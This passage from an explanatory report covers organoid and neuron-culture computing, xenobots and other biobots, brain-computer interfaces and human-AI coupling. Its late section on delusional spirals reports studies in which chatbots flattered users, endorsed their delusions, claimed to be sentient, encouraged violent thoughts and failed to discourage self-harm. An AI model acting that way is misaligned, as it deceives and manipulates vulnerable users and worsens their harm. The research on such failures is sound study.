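In other experiments, the tissue transforms a signal and a trained program interprets the result. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, used this approach at the University of Bristol. A robotic arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet, ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight areas and converted the activity in each area into pulses for one of the eight electrodes on an organoid about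 half a millimeter wide. The organoids belonged to FinalSpark, which rents access to them over the internet. A standard classifier then learned to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode.

With one organoid, the classifier was right about 61% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for guessing. With the combined output of three organoids, it reached 83%. But when Liu and colleagues gave the same classifier the stimulation pattern without any organoid, it reached 82%. The software that prepared the pulses had already made the letters easy to distinguish. A single organoid lost some of this information, and three together recovered it.

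The organoids did appear to help when the researchers added noise. With one type of noise, the three-organoid system still reached 83%, while the classifier without organoids fell to 55%. Liu and colleagues consider this the tissue's main contribution. However, they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids could not have filtered it out. The advantage may come from having three different versions of the same signal, which would help even if they came from electronic circuits. Testing three artificial circuits in place of the organoids would settle this. The organoids also received no feedback, and Liu and colleagues state that the experiment is not a direct test of learning.

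In a demonstration of the shooter game Doom on a CL1, software could account for even more of the play. Cortical Labs says that the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" and often die in the game. According to R&D World, the CL1 receives stimulation commands and returns spike counts, while the game and a set of trainable artificial neural networks run on another computer. If play improves, the artificial networks may have learned to use whatever the neurons do. The developer included options for removing the neurons' contribution, so that others can check whether the cells matter. The same check would be useful in every experiment of this kind.

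In work published in *Nature Electronics* in April 2026, Princeton University engineers combined training living tissue with training software. They grew about 70,000 neurons around a flexible three-dimensional mesh of tiny wires, which let them stimulate and record cells throughout the network. According to Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing*, they followed the network for more than six months, tried ways to strengthen and weaken its connections, and trained an algorithm to recognize patterns of pulses. The system correctly distinguished patterns that differed in location in one test and in timing in another.

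The paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing*, describes the tissue as a reservoir. In reservoir computing, a complicated system turns an input into a rich pattern of activity, and a simple program learns to interpret that pattern. A pond could be a reservoir, because stones dropped in different places make different ripples, and a program could learn to infer where they fell without the pond learning anything. The Princeton neurons did more than a pond would, because stimulation changed their connections. But distinguishing two patterns of pulses is trivial for software that receives the pulses directly. The more important advance is the mesh, which lets researchers observe and alter the same living network for months.

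### Fifteen machines working together

A living culture that performs well today may do badly tomorrow, so Cortical Labs has tried connecting several. In October 2026, it presented HIVE, a system of 15 CL1s, at a conference in Washington. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports the company's preliminary results. Connecting seven machines raised accuracy in recognizing symbols from about 80% to 99%. In a task of guiding a character across a grid, a deep Q-network (DQN) reached about 32% of the maximum score and the best single machine reached 40%. Several machines that chose moves jointly reached about 70%, and groups that each handled part of the task reached about 80%.

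Much of this gain could come from simple voting. If seven cultures each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The cultures don't have to influence each other, and seven mediocre programs would benefit in the same way. HIVE is therefore a sensible solution to unreliable cells, which is how Kagan presents it, but it is weaker evidence of a "hive mind".

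Cortical Labs also says that the connected cultures seemed to divide up tasks without being taught to. That would be much more interesting than voting, but the 80% score cannot demonstrate it. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned parts of the task to different groups of machines in that test. To show that the cultures specialized by themselves, the company would need to record each one's activity before and after connecting them, and show that the change depended on signals from the others. A comparison with a DQN would also have to count every culture's practice, not just the character's moves.

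### Lifespan and reproducibility

The CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six months, and FinalSpark's organoids remain active for up to about 100 days. Since the neurons in *Embodied Neurocomputation* took about three months to prepare, a culture may be useful for little longer than it takes to grow. Nobody can yet copy a trained culture's connections into a new one, the way a programmer can copy a trained artificial network in seconds. When a culture dies, what it learned is lost and its replacement has to start again.

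Differences between cultures make results hard to repeat. Schottlender and colleagues found in later experiments that activity in their culture had become concentrated in one small part of the chip. Accuracy fell, and adjusting the settings did not fix it. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over several cultures. They also had to redesign their electrode layout between stages because neurons covered the first one unevenly. Better manufacturing could reduce these problems, but for now a good result from one culture is weak evidence about the next.

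### Energy use, including life support

Supporters of living computers often cite the brain's low energy use. Tian-Ming Fu, a leader of the Princeton project, says the brain uses about a millionth of the power that today's AI systems use for similar tasks. Cortical Labs advertises that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". Nobody has shown that cultures can master complex tasks, and a dish of neurons isn't necessarily as efficient as a whole brain.

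A dish of neurons needs machines to do the work of a body. Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. They cite an estimate of 10 to 20 watts for the human brain, so a CL1 uses at least as much power as an entire brain, with about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons. The measurement leaves out the incubators in which the cells first grow, as well as supplies and labor. At an installation of 20 CL1s in Singapore, technicians provide gases and a fresh mixture of nutrients every three days, according to Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026).

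Comparisons of power use with digital computers often ignore how much work each machine does. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market* contrasts the 850 to 1,000 watts used by a rack of CL1s with the tens of kilowatts used by AI equipment in a data center. But that AI equipment can run large language models, while the CL1s have not yet mastered a small grid. Zhou and colleagues note that a workstation with a graphics processor uses around 600 watts, but warn that nobody can yet directly compare the computing capacity of neurons and chips.

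At 22.7 watts, a culture uses about 6 to 11 watt-hours to take 150 steps in the grid, roughly enough to charge a phone halfway or more. With that energy, an ordinary laptop could run a network as small as the DQN through the same 150 steps thousands of times. The neurons themselves may be efficient, but the computer that keeps them alive currently is not. That may improve if one life-support system can serve many more neurons, because pumps and heaters need not grow in proportion to the number of cells. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is "years or decades away" from challenging conventional chips.

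## What can robots built from living cells or joined to animals do?

Neurons in a dish cannot travel, so they can act only through a computer. Once built, a xenobot moves through water without a computer, pushed by its own cells, which live on yolk left over from the egg. Most of what biobots do follows from the shape of their bodies, and nobody has yet shown that one learns from experience. Robots that use living muscle as a motor, or that steer an insect, are better understood and easier to direct.

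### Designing a xenobot in simulation

The first xenobots came from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) combined passive skin tissue with heart muscle, which contracts without an outside signal. They had to work out how to arrange the two so that the body would travel.

The researchers designed the bodies with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm started with random bodies made of small cubes, each either passive or contracting. It simulated each body for ten seconds and scored it by how far it ended up from its starting point. It then deleted poor designs and replaced them with randomly altered copies of better ones. The researchers repeated the search 100 times from different random starts, which gave them a varied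 set of candidates.

Their first designs moved in ways that real tissue could not. The simulation placed the bodies on dry land and let the algorithm fine-tune the timing of each contraction, so the bodies bounded along, entirely off the ground for 47% of each stride. The researchers then added water to the simulation and randomized the timing, so the algorithm had to find shapes that would move even if the muscle was badly coordinated. They also rejected designs that were more than half muscle, and those with gaps narrower than a tenth of a millimeter, which living tissue tends to close.

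The researchers built the chosen design by hand. They placed a piece of tissue that would become heart muscle between two layers that would become skin, let the layers heal together, and carved the tissue with forceps and a hot wire 13 microns thick. They also stopped the skin from growing cilia, tiny beating hairs that would have moved the body, so that any movement had to come from the muscle.

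Six xenobots built this way moved in the direction the simulation predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, they traveled much less, as the simulation also predicted. An inverted xenobot has the same cells and the same amount of muscle, so the arrangement of the tissue must have made the difference.

The heart cells also helped by synchronizing their contractions, which nobody had designed them to do. The simulation had treated their timing as random. Kriegman argues in *Biological Robots* that this is why it makes sense to start with living material. It is extremely difficult to get a soft artificial robot to do more than wiggle in place, whereas making a xenobot mostly meant putting the right material into the right shape.

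Xenobots can also repair themselves. According to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* (2025), xenobots cut about halfway through closed their wounds within 15 minutes, and none died. This repair is goal-directed in the minimal sense that a thermostat is, because the body returns to the same state after a disturbance. Their swimming and crawling do not yet meet even that standard, because nobody has shown a xenobot correcting its course toward a destination. Another reported ability, carrying an object in a pouch, occurred only in simulation.

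### Building new xenobots from loose cells

The xenobots that made other xenobots were simpler and had no heart muscle. About 3,000 future skin cells stuck together in a ball, grew cilia and began to swim (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*). Each ball lasted 10 to 14 days before its yolk ran out.

The researchers placed 12 of these balls in a dish among about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam overnight, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop over five days into a new ball that swam. The researchers then moved the offspring to a clean dish with more loose cells. No offspring formed in dishes of loose cells without adult xenobots, so the cells were not clumping together unaided.

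The process soon stopped. Offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim. The original xenobots produced only one generation in four of the five trials, and two in the fifth, which had the most crowded dish.

An evolutionary algorithm then looked for a parent shape that would keep the process going for longer. It gave each shape a score, *f*:

*f* = *g* + *s* / *p*

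Here *g* is the number of generations, *s* is the size of the largest pile at the end of the simulation, and *p* is the size a pile needs to become a new xenobot. A shape that produced no offspring but built a pile 74% of the necessary size would score 0.74. This let the algorithm give credit to shapes that came close to reproducing and improve on them.

The best shape the researchers could build was a C, which trapped loose cells in its opening. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection cut short the trial with two. Three trials are few, but the parents' first offspring were also much larger than those of round xenobots, which fits the explanation that replication stops when offspring become too small.

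The press release *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) described offspring that "look and move just like themselves". This is true of the round xenobots but not of the C-shaped ones, whose offspring were balls. The researchers had carved the C shape by hand, and there was no mechanism to pass it on to the offspring.

A xenobot parent only pushes together cells that people have supplied. It contributes none of its own cells or genes, whereas a plant, an animal or a dividing cell makes its offspring out of its own body and passes on its genes. Xenobot offspring resemble their parent because frog cells that would normally become skin form swimming balls whenever enough of them stick together. An improvement in one parent's shape disappears in the next generation, so natural selection has almost nothing to act on.

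Xenobots also need a lot of help to replicate. Each batch of loose cells came from 30 frog embryos. The researchers had to keep the dish still, uncontaminated and within the temperature range that suits frog embryos, and they had to separate each generation from its parents. Kriegman and colleagues also simulated xenobots that pushed wires into place as they multiplied, completing electric circuits that lit lamps, though no real xenobot has assembled a circuit. The number of lit lamps grew with the square of time, but only because the simulation kept providing new cells and parts.

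Xenobots produce offspring by gathering cells, perhaps without aiming to reproduce. Earlier xenobots swept inert particles into piles as a side effect of moving around, and the same movements produce offspring when the particles are living cells that stick together. There would be better evidence of a goal if xenobots searched more widely when cells were scarce, or found a way around a barrier to reach them.

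### Do xenobots have memories?

Xenobots respond to some changes around them. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed from organismal influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven xenobots moved faster and straighter under vibration, then went back to swimming in circles. In an undated interview with IAI TV, Levin said that xenobots also switch on genes associated with hearing, and called the response to sound a new property that frog embryos lack.

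This is evidence that the xenobots are sensitive to vibration, but not that they remember it. To show memory, researchers would need to find that an earlier exposure changed the xenobots' later behavior. They could repeat the vibration many times, see whether the response weakened, and test whether it stayed weak after a rest. They would also need to rule out tiredness and damage, perhaps by checking that the xenobots still responded normally to a different stimulus.

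Some descriptions go well beyond the results. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) says xenobots have "environmental memory" and lists goal-orientation among their capacities. Levin often uses "memory" to mean something other than recalling past events. In the IAI interview, he described "pattern-memories", which specify what structure a group of cells should build. He pointed out that evolution never selected anything for being a good xenobot, and asked where the pattern for a xenobot's body could have come from.

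As Levin says, xenobots have no evolutionary history of their own, but their cells do. Frog skin cells already stick together, heal wounds and grow cilia, and these abilities may be enough to make a xenobot without any stored plan for one. Kriegman and colleagues attribute the round shape to surface tension, which also makes soap bubbles round. Levin's idea is more useful when cells restore a complicated structure after very different injuries, which surface tension alone cannot explain.

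### Anthrobots and damaged neurons

Adult human cells can also form moving biobots, so the flexibility seen in xenobots is not limited to frog embryos. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, made these biobots from donors' airway cells and called them anthrobots. Each one grew without carving from a single cell in a gel over two weeks, forming a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside. After the researchers dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a liquid, the cilia appeared on the outside within about a week, and many of the balls began to swim.

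Anthrobots are 30 to 500 microns across, travel at 5 to 50 microns per second and live for 45 to 60 days. About half of the 2,281 balls the researchers followed never moved. Those that did mostly swam in circles, straight lines or gentle curves, and tended to keep to one pattern. An anthrobot that was circling during one 30-second period had a 92% chance of still circling in the next.

The anthrobots' shape and the placement of their cilia could explain this consistency more simply than a preference would. Small, round anthrobots with cilia all over tended to stay in place, probably because the cilia pushed in every direction and canceled one another out. Those with cilia concentrated on one side usually swam in circles. The researchers found a strong association between shape and movement but did not change the shapes to test whether they caused the differences in movement.

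Their most surprising result came from a sheet of human neurons with a gap scratched through it. They let several anthrobots fuse into a clump and placed it across the gap. In five of ten attempts, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days, and each time neurons grew across the gap beneath it, about as densely as in the undamaged sheet. The rest of the scratch stayed much emptier. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, had no such effect, so simple pressure does not explain the result.

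Gumuskaya and colleagues placed the anthrobots at the damage, so what they describe as repair did not involve the anthrobots finding the damage or setting out to fix it. It is also unclear whether the neurons needed anthrobots in particular. Living cells release many chemicals, so a clump of ordinary airway tissue that could not swim might have worked equally well, and it would be a better control than agarose. Cause and effect are also unclear in the five successful bridges, because a clump may have been more likely to stay attached where neurons were already growing beneath it.

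If other laboratories reproduce the effect, it could be medically valuable whatever its cause. The researchers measured only how densely neurons covered the gap, so the next step would be to test whether the new growth carries signals across it. They leave open whether anthrobots have preferences or can learn.

### Adding neurons to a biobot

Neurobots are xenobots with neurons inside. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) separated cells from about 50 frog embryos, waited three hours and let them clump together again, because young frog cells tend to become neurons if they spend at least three hours apart. A freshly cut piece of future skin curls into a bowl and closes within about 30 minutes, which gave the researchers just enough time to put a clump inside.

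The cells became neurons and grew long branches, some of which reached toward the surface. They contained a protein found at the connections between neurons. For some neurobots, the researchers used neural cells with an added gene for a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. They saw activity in every neurobot they recorded. No two neurobots had the same arrangement of neurons.

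It is less clear whether these neurons control anything. Fotowat and colleagues filmed nearly 50 neurobots and 48 biobots without neurons for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ clearly in average speed, distance traveled or area covered, but neurobots spent less time idle and took more complicated paths. The researchers measured complexity by counting the different rhythms in a path, so a steady circle scored 1 and a biobot that stayed still scored 0.

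Both differences were only just statistically significant, and neither would survive a standard correction for comparing six aspects of movement. The researchers also made "sham" biobots, whose extra cells had not had time to become neurons. These took somewhat more complicated paths too, although the increase was not significant. Fotowat and colleagues accept that something other than signals from neurons must explain at least part of the effect. Neurobots with more neural growth did not reliably take more complicated paths, which also counts against a simple link between neurons and movement.

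A drug that causes seizures in animals made the movements of 14 of 16 ordinary biobots simpler, while most of the neurobots moved in more complicated ways. Neurons may therefore have altered the response. But the drug also affected ordinary biobots, which have no neurons, so it clearly acts on other cells too. Neurobots also have fewer ciliated cells for their size, so their skin might respond differently.

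Neurobots had also switched on many genes that animals use for vision, including genes for light-sensitive pigments. Fotowat and colleagues suggest that neurobots could detect light, which would be easy to check by shining a light on one side of the dish. The researchers could not match neural activity with movement in their recordings because the neurobots kept rotating out of focus. To show that neurons control movement, they would need to switch the neurons on and off and see whether the cilia responded. They propose doing this with light-controlled neurons.

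### Muscle as a motor

Other engineers avoid these uncertainties by using living tissue only as a motor. In September 2026, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented a thin swimming robot about the size of a stick of gum. *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze* (Chu, 2026) describes its body as a film of gel with two fins, each covered in a layer of muscle cells. The cells are genetically modified to twitch in response to light. When the researchers flash a light on one fin, the fin flaps and pulls the robot through the water. They steer by choosing which fin to light and how often.

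Researchers who could see the walls chose the robot's route as it swam through a simple maze. At its fastest, the robot covers about four body lengths a minute, compared with up to 65 for an Olympic swimmer. Its main achievement is to show that a single layer of muscle, much thinner than a hair, can produce enough force to move a robot through water.

*Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles* (Thompson, 2026) describes robots from Northwestern University whose lab-grown muscle contains conductive fibers that both stimulate it and record its activity. This creates a closed loop in which the electronics can adjust each stimulus according to how the muscle responded to the last one. The recorded signals can also show whether the muscle is healthy, which could make the system useful for testing drugs.

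Muscle needs this kind of monitoring because it changes over time. It can tire or die, and *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a muscle-powered device that grows stronger with use. Few people would call that lasting effect of past activity a memory, so evidence that past events leave a trace in a xenobot's tissue is not enough to show that it has memory.

Muscle and cilia also suit different jobs. Muscle can move fairly large frames, but it usually needs an artificial skeleton and outside stimulation. Cilia beat without either, but robots that use them are hard to steer. *AggreBots* (2025) suggests growing pieces of tissue separately and joining them into larger biobots, which could let engineers choose where the ciliated parts go instead of accepting whatever pattern the cells produce.

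### Robots in groups of animals

A robot can also influence animals without being physically connected to them. In the best-known example, a 2007 experiment, José Halloy and colleagues put small autonomous robots among cockroaches. Cockroaches like to rest together in dark places. Given two identical shelters, most of a group usually ends up in the same one, because each cockroach is more likely to stay where others are already resting. A small early majority therefore grows through positive feedback.

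The robots followed a similar rule, and the cockroaches accepted them. According to Solé and colleagues, the robots reproduced the chemical cues, movement patterns and physical contact that matter in cockroach society. Halloy and colleagues then programmed the robots to prefer a lighter shelter, which cockroaches usually avoid. Although the robots were in the minority, the mixed groups chose the lighter shelter more often than cockroaches did on their own.

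The robots shifted the early balance without giving orders, and the cockroaches' own tendency to gather amplified that shift, so no single robot or cockroach made the choice. The experimenters chose the robots' programmed preference, so the robots' part of the outcome reflects a human goal. This kind of influence works on decisions that a group already makes collectively, and it would be much harder to get cockroaches to do something that no cockroach does.

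Researchers have used the same approach with fish. According to Solé and colleagues, a few robots that look and move like real fish can change the direction of a school. Scientists can change a robot's behavior and see how the school responds, which lets them test ideas about leadership that they could not settle by watching fish alone. For farm animals, *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012) mentions robots that communicate with chickens and technology for managing cattle grazing.

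### Steering insects by remote control

To steer a single insect, engineers typically fix a small electronic backpack to a cockroach and connect it to the antennae with electrodes. A cockroach normally turns away when one antenna touches an obstacle, and an electrical pulse to that antenna can produce the same turn. The operator uses pulses to choose a general direction, while the insect's nervous system keeps it upright and places its feet. Researchers have also steered flying beetles by stimulating their nervous systems or flight muscles.

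A cockroach can already climb over rubble, squeeze through cracks and recover from a fall, which are difficult and energy-hungry tasks for a robot of the same size. The electronics therefore need power only for steering, communication and sensors. In 2025, Singapore sent ten cockroaches fitted with these electronics to Myanmar to help search collapsed buildings after an earthquake.

The insect's independence also makes it unreliable. It may stop, hide or follow a wall instead of obeying a pulse, and its response can weaken as the pulses continue. A program that tracks the insect can correct some of these errors by sending new pulses when it strays. The Northwestern robot uses a similar closed loop, but the insect also has its own senses, habits and needs.

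The table shows which part of each system does the sensing, deciding and moving. "Not shown" means nobody has demonstrated the ability, which does not rule it out.

| System | What senses | What decides | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobot with heart muscle | Not shown | Not shown; the arrangement of tissue sets the direction | Frog heart muscle |
| Xenobot with cilia | Its cells, which respond to vibration | Not shown | Cilia on frog skin cells |
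| Anthrobot | Not shown | Not shown; its path is linked to its shape and cilia | Cilia on human airway cells |
| Neurobot | Not shown, though genes for detecting light are active | Possibly its neurons, but control of movement is unproven | Cilia on frog skin cells |
| MIT swimmer | The researchers, who watch it | The researchers, who aim the light | Muscle cells on gel fins |
| Northwestern walker | Conductive fibers in the muscle | The electronic controller | Lab-grown muscle |
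| Cockroaches with robots | Cockroaches and robots | The group, after people set the robots' preferences | Cockroaches and robots |
| Steered cockroach | The insect, plus any sensors it carries | The operator or program sets the direction; the insect controls its steps | The insect's legs |

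## When do a person and a machine act as one agent?

An operator who steers a cockroach chooses its direction, and the insect controls its own legs. With a brain-computer interface (BCI), which converts recorded brain activity into commands for a device, the person usually chooses the goal and software handles the details. The person and the software can depend on each other so closely that it is hard to tell which produced a given word or movement. Chatbots raise the same question without surgery, and they also show how such a partnership can go wrong.

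### What a speech implant reads and what software infers

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows one man who used a BCI at home. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. When he joined the trial in 2023, he was 45 and paralyzed, and few people could understand his speech.

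Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of a man's cortex that controls the speech muscles. The electrodes detect the activity of nearby neurons when he tries to talk, so the implant is closer to reading movements than thoughts. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely he is to be attempting each of 39 English speech sounds. Language models then search for the most probable sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The sentence on the screen therefore depends partly on his brain activity and partly on which sentences are common in English. He decides what to try to say and can correct the result by looking at buttons on the screen. He can also move a cursor by trying to move his hand.

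The man used the system for more than 3,800 hours, mostly with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, up from about six with a head-controlled mouse.

When the researchers asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right at its best. In his own conversations, it got 53.3% of sentences right immediately. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% mostly correct. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because a sentence with one wrong word isn't counted as right. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, 94% accuracy per word would leave only about half of them perfect. But 99% accuracy would leave about nine in ten perfect, so conversation was still harder than the test. One reason is that he came to prefer mouthing words silently,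 which tired him less but lowered the decoder's accuracy in tests to 96.5%.

Because language models assemble the words, a mistake can look like a good sentence. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. A listener could not tell which part was wrong, so he has to catch such errors himself. His judgments also shape the decoder, because its main training runs used only everyday sentences he had confirmed as correct.

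This evidence comes from one participant, whose implant needs wires through the skull and about 20 minutes of daily setup by caregivers. Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted device, says its first user has spoken in real time in her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

### When software also chooses the movement

A decoder infers what the user is attempting. An AI "copilot" also infers the user's goal and helps to reach it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one with a wearable BCI that records electrical activity through the scalp, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The copilot improved a paralyzed participant's cursor control fourfold. It also let the participant complete robotic-arm tasks that were impossible without it, as Science Media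 Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) reports.

An AI copilot could make a great difference to someone who cannot move. But a higher score with the copilot does not mean that the brain-computer interface (BCI) reads the brain better. If a table holds only four blocks, software that reaches for the nearest one will often be right by chance. Running the copilot with meaningless brain signals would show how much of the success comes from the software alone.

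### Implants that contain living neurons

Every electrode that enters the brain destroys some tissue, which limits how many a person can have. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* describes an alternative the company is developing, an implant that contains living neurons. Their cell bodies stay in a device on the brain's surface, while their fibers grow into the brain and connect with its cells.

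The published evidence comes from mice. Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, loaded about 90,000 mouse neurons into a grid of tiny wells and placed it on the brain. An added gene made the neurons fire in response to light. In each trial, a mouse poked its nose into a left or right port to report whether the researchers had stimulated the implant, and received water if it was correct. Five of nine mice learned to do this within three weeks, but none of the 12 control mice did. Some of the controls had implants with neurons that lacked the added gene, so the successful mice were not just seeing the light or feeling its heat.

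The implant therefore passed only a yes or no to the brain. Mice can detect the stimulation of a few hundred neurons, and these implants contained tens of thousands, so a few working connections might have been enough. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes mouse experiments in which information also went the other way. Eleven mice had to change the pitch of a tone by altering the activity of grafted neurons, and as a group they beat chance by the third day.

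As of April 2026, nobody had tried such an implant in a human brain. Science Corporation's first sensor for people will contain no neurons, according to The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026). In November, its co-founder Max Hodak said he hoped to test a version with living neurons in a person within 16 months. Living tissue would then connect the person and the device, but that alone would not make them one agent, since a mouse could use its graft as a cue just as it uses a sound.

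### Three classes of human-AI coupling

Solé and colleagues classify partnerships between people and AI by how the two affect each other, whether or not a wire connects them. They describe each partner as having a repertoire of possible actions. A hybrid exists where the two repertoires overlap, and it lasts only while the partners stay coordinated. There are three classes, and the third has two forms:

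| Class | Complexity of the AI | Exchange between person and AI | Who keeps control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Low | Low | The person | A robot vacuum cleaner; the early chatbot ELIZA |
| Co-operative | High | Low or moderate | Both, while their goals remain compatible | A language model used as a collaborator |
| Integrated, regulated | High | High | The person can still monitor and correct the pair | Future BCIs |
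| Integrated, dysregulated | High | High | The person's control has weakened | The "humanbot", a person overattached to a chatbot |

The paper is inconsistent about the dimensions of this space. Its text lists the AI's cognitive complexity, the depth of the exchange and the person's feedback control over the exchange. The figure caption replaces feedback control with the person's cognitive complexity. The difference matters because a very intelligent person can lose control of an exchange, and Solé and colleagues say that dysregulation does not require low cognitive capacity. On the caption's axes, a careful user and a deluded user of equal intelligence could occupy the same point. The text's axes are more useful because they separate these users.

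The classes also combine how closely the partners are connected with how much the machine decides, although the two can vary independently. The speech implant and the man have a rich, continuous exchange, which suggests an integrated hybrid, but the implant's decoder has no goals of its own and serves him as an instrument. The UCLA copilot receives a much weaker signal from the brain but decides more than the speech decoder does.

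### How errors grow in a conversation

In a dysregulated hybrid, feedback amplifies errors instead of correcting them. For example, someone might mention a mistaken idea to a chatbot, which agrees and elaborates. The person takes this as confirmation and returns with a stronger version of the idea. Solé and colleagues list isolation, emotional imbalance, cognitive impairment and overattachment among the conditions that can weaken a person's ability to stop this cycle.

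A simple calculation shows why a small loss of control can matter so much:

next error = current error × *a* × (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is how much the chatbot amplifies the error, and *c* is the share that the person's checking removes. If the chatbot enlarges every error by 20%, *a* is 1.2. If the person then removes 30% of the error, the error shrinks by 16% per exchange. If the person removes only 10%, the error grows by 8% per exchange and doubles after nine. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a less agreeable chatbot can stop the growth just as well as a more careful user can.

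*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them recruited through a support group. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest.

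These logs fit the description of a dysregulated hybrid, but they cannot show that chatbots caused the delusions, because someone who is already becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so we cannot estimate from the study how common such cases are. The paper also cites a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. It is just as hard to separate cause from effect in those notes.

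In a later experiment, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 users and had other models reply to the same messages. Delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies. It fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4 but was still about 70% with a version of Grok 4.20. Since the users' messages were identical, this difference came from the models.

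The improvement since the original conversations is smaller than it looks, because the researchers deliberately selected harmful exchanges. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again. GPT-5.4 scored about 35 points higher than that rerun, compared with 71 points higher than the original replies.

Longer conversations made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short safety test could therefore miss the conditions in which a spiral develops. But the experiment did not test a whole spiral, because the new replies never affected what the user wrote next.

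Solé and colleagues attribute dysregulation to a breakdown in the person's ability to stabilize the exchange. *DelusionEval* suggests this is only part of the explanation. The same person could be in a regulated hybrid with one chatbot and a dysregulated one with another, so researchers need to measure control for each pair of person and chatbot.

### Can two coupled systems be one mind?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. Inga believes the museum is at that address even when she isn't thinking about it. Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that the address written in it should count as one of his beliefs too.

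Clark and Chalmers did not count everything a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information before writing it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary. A chatbot on a phone can meet the first three conditions but often fails the fourth, because it produces claims that the user has never considered. Awkwardly, a deluded user who believes everything a chatbot says meets the trust condition better than a careful user who checks, so by that condition the pair seems more like one mind when the user is less likely to catch the chatbot's errors.

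In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always been hybrid thinkers who rely on tools. He gives the example of human Go players, whose moves became more original after programs began to beat them. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging when to trust AI, which suggests that automatic trust is a poor goal when a tool writes its own entries.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal connection does not make two things parts of one mind. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms, but the expansion does not extend into the air. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people interpret them.

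The thermostat example shows that coupling is not enough. It doesn't refute Clark and Chalmers, because their argument rests on the notebook doing the job of a memory. Whether that is sufficient depends on what a belief is, but agency in this field's minimal sense requires less. The man and his decoder are one agent when they produce a sentence, because together they keep returning to what he meant despite drifting signals and misread words, and neither could do so alone. They can be one agent for this task even if all the thinking and feeling is his.

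### Who is responsible when a joint action causes harm?

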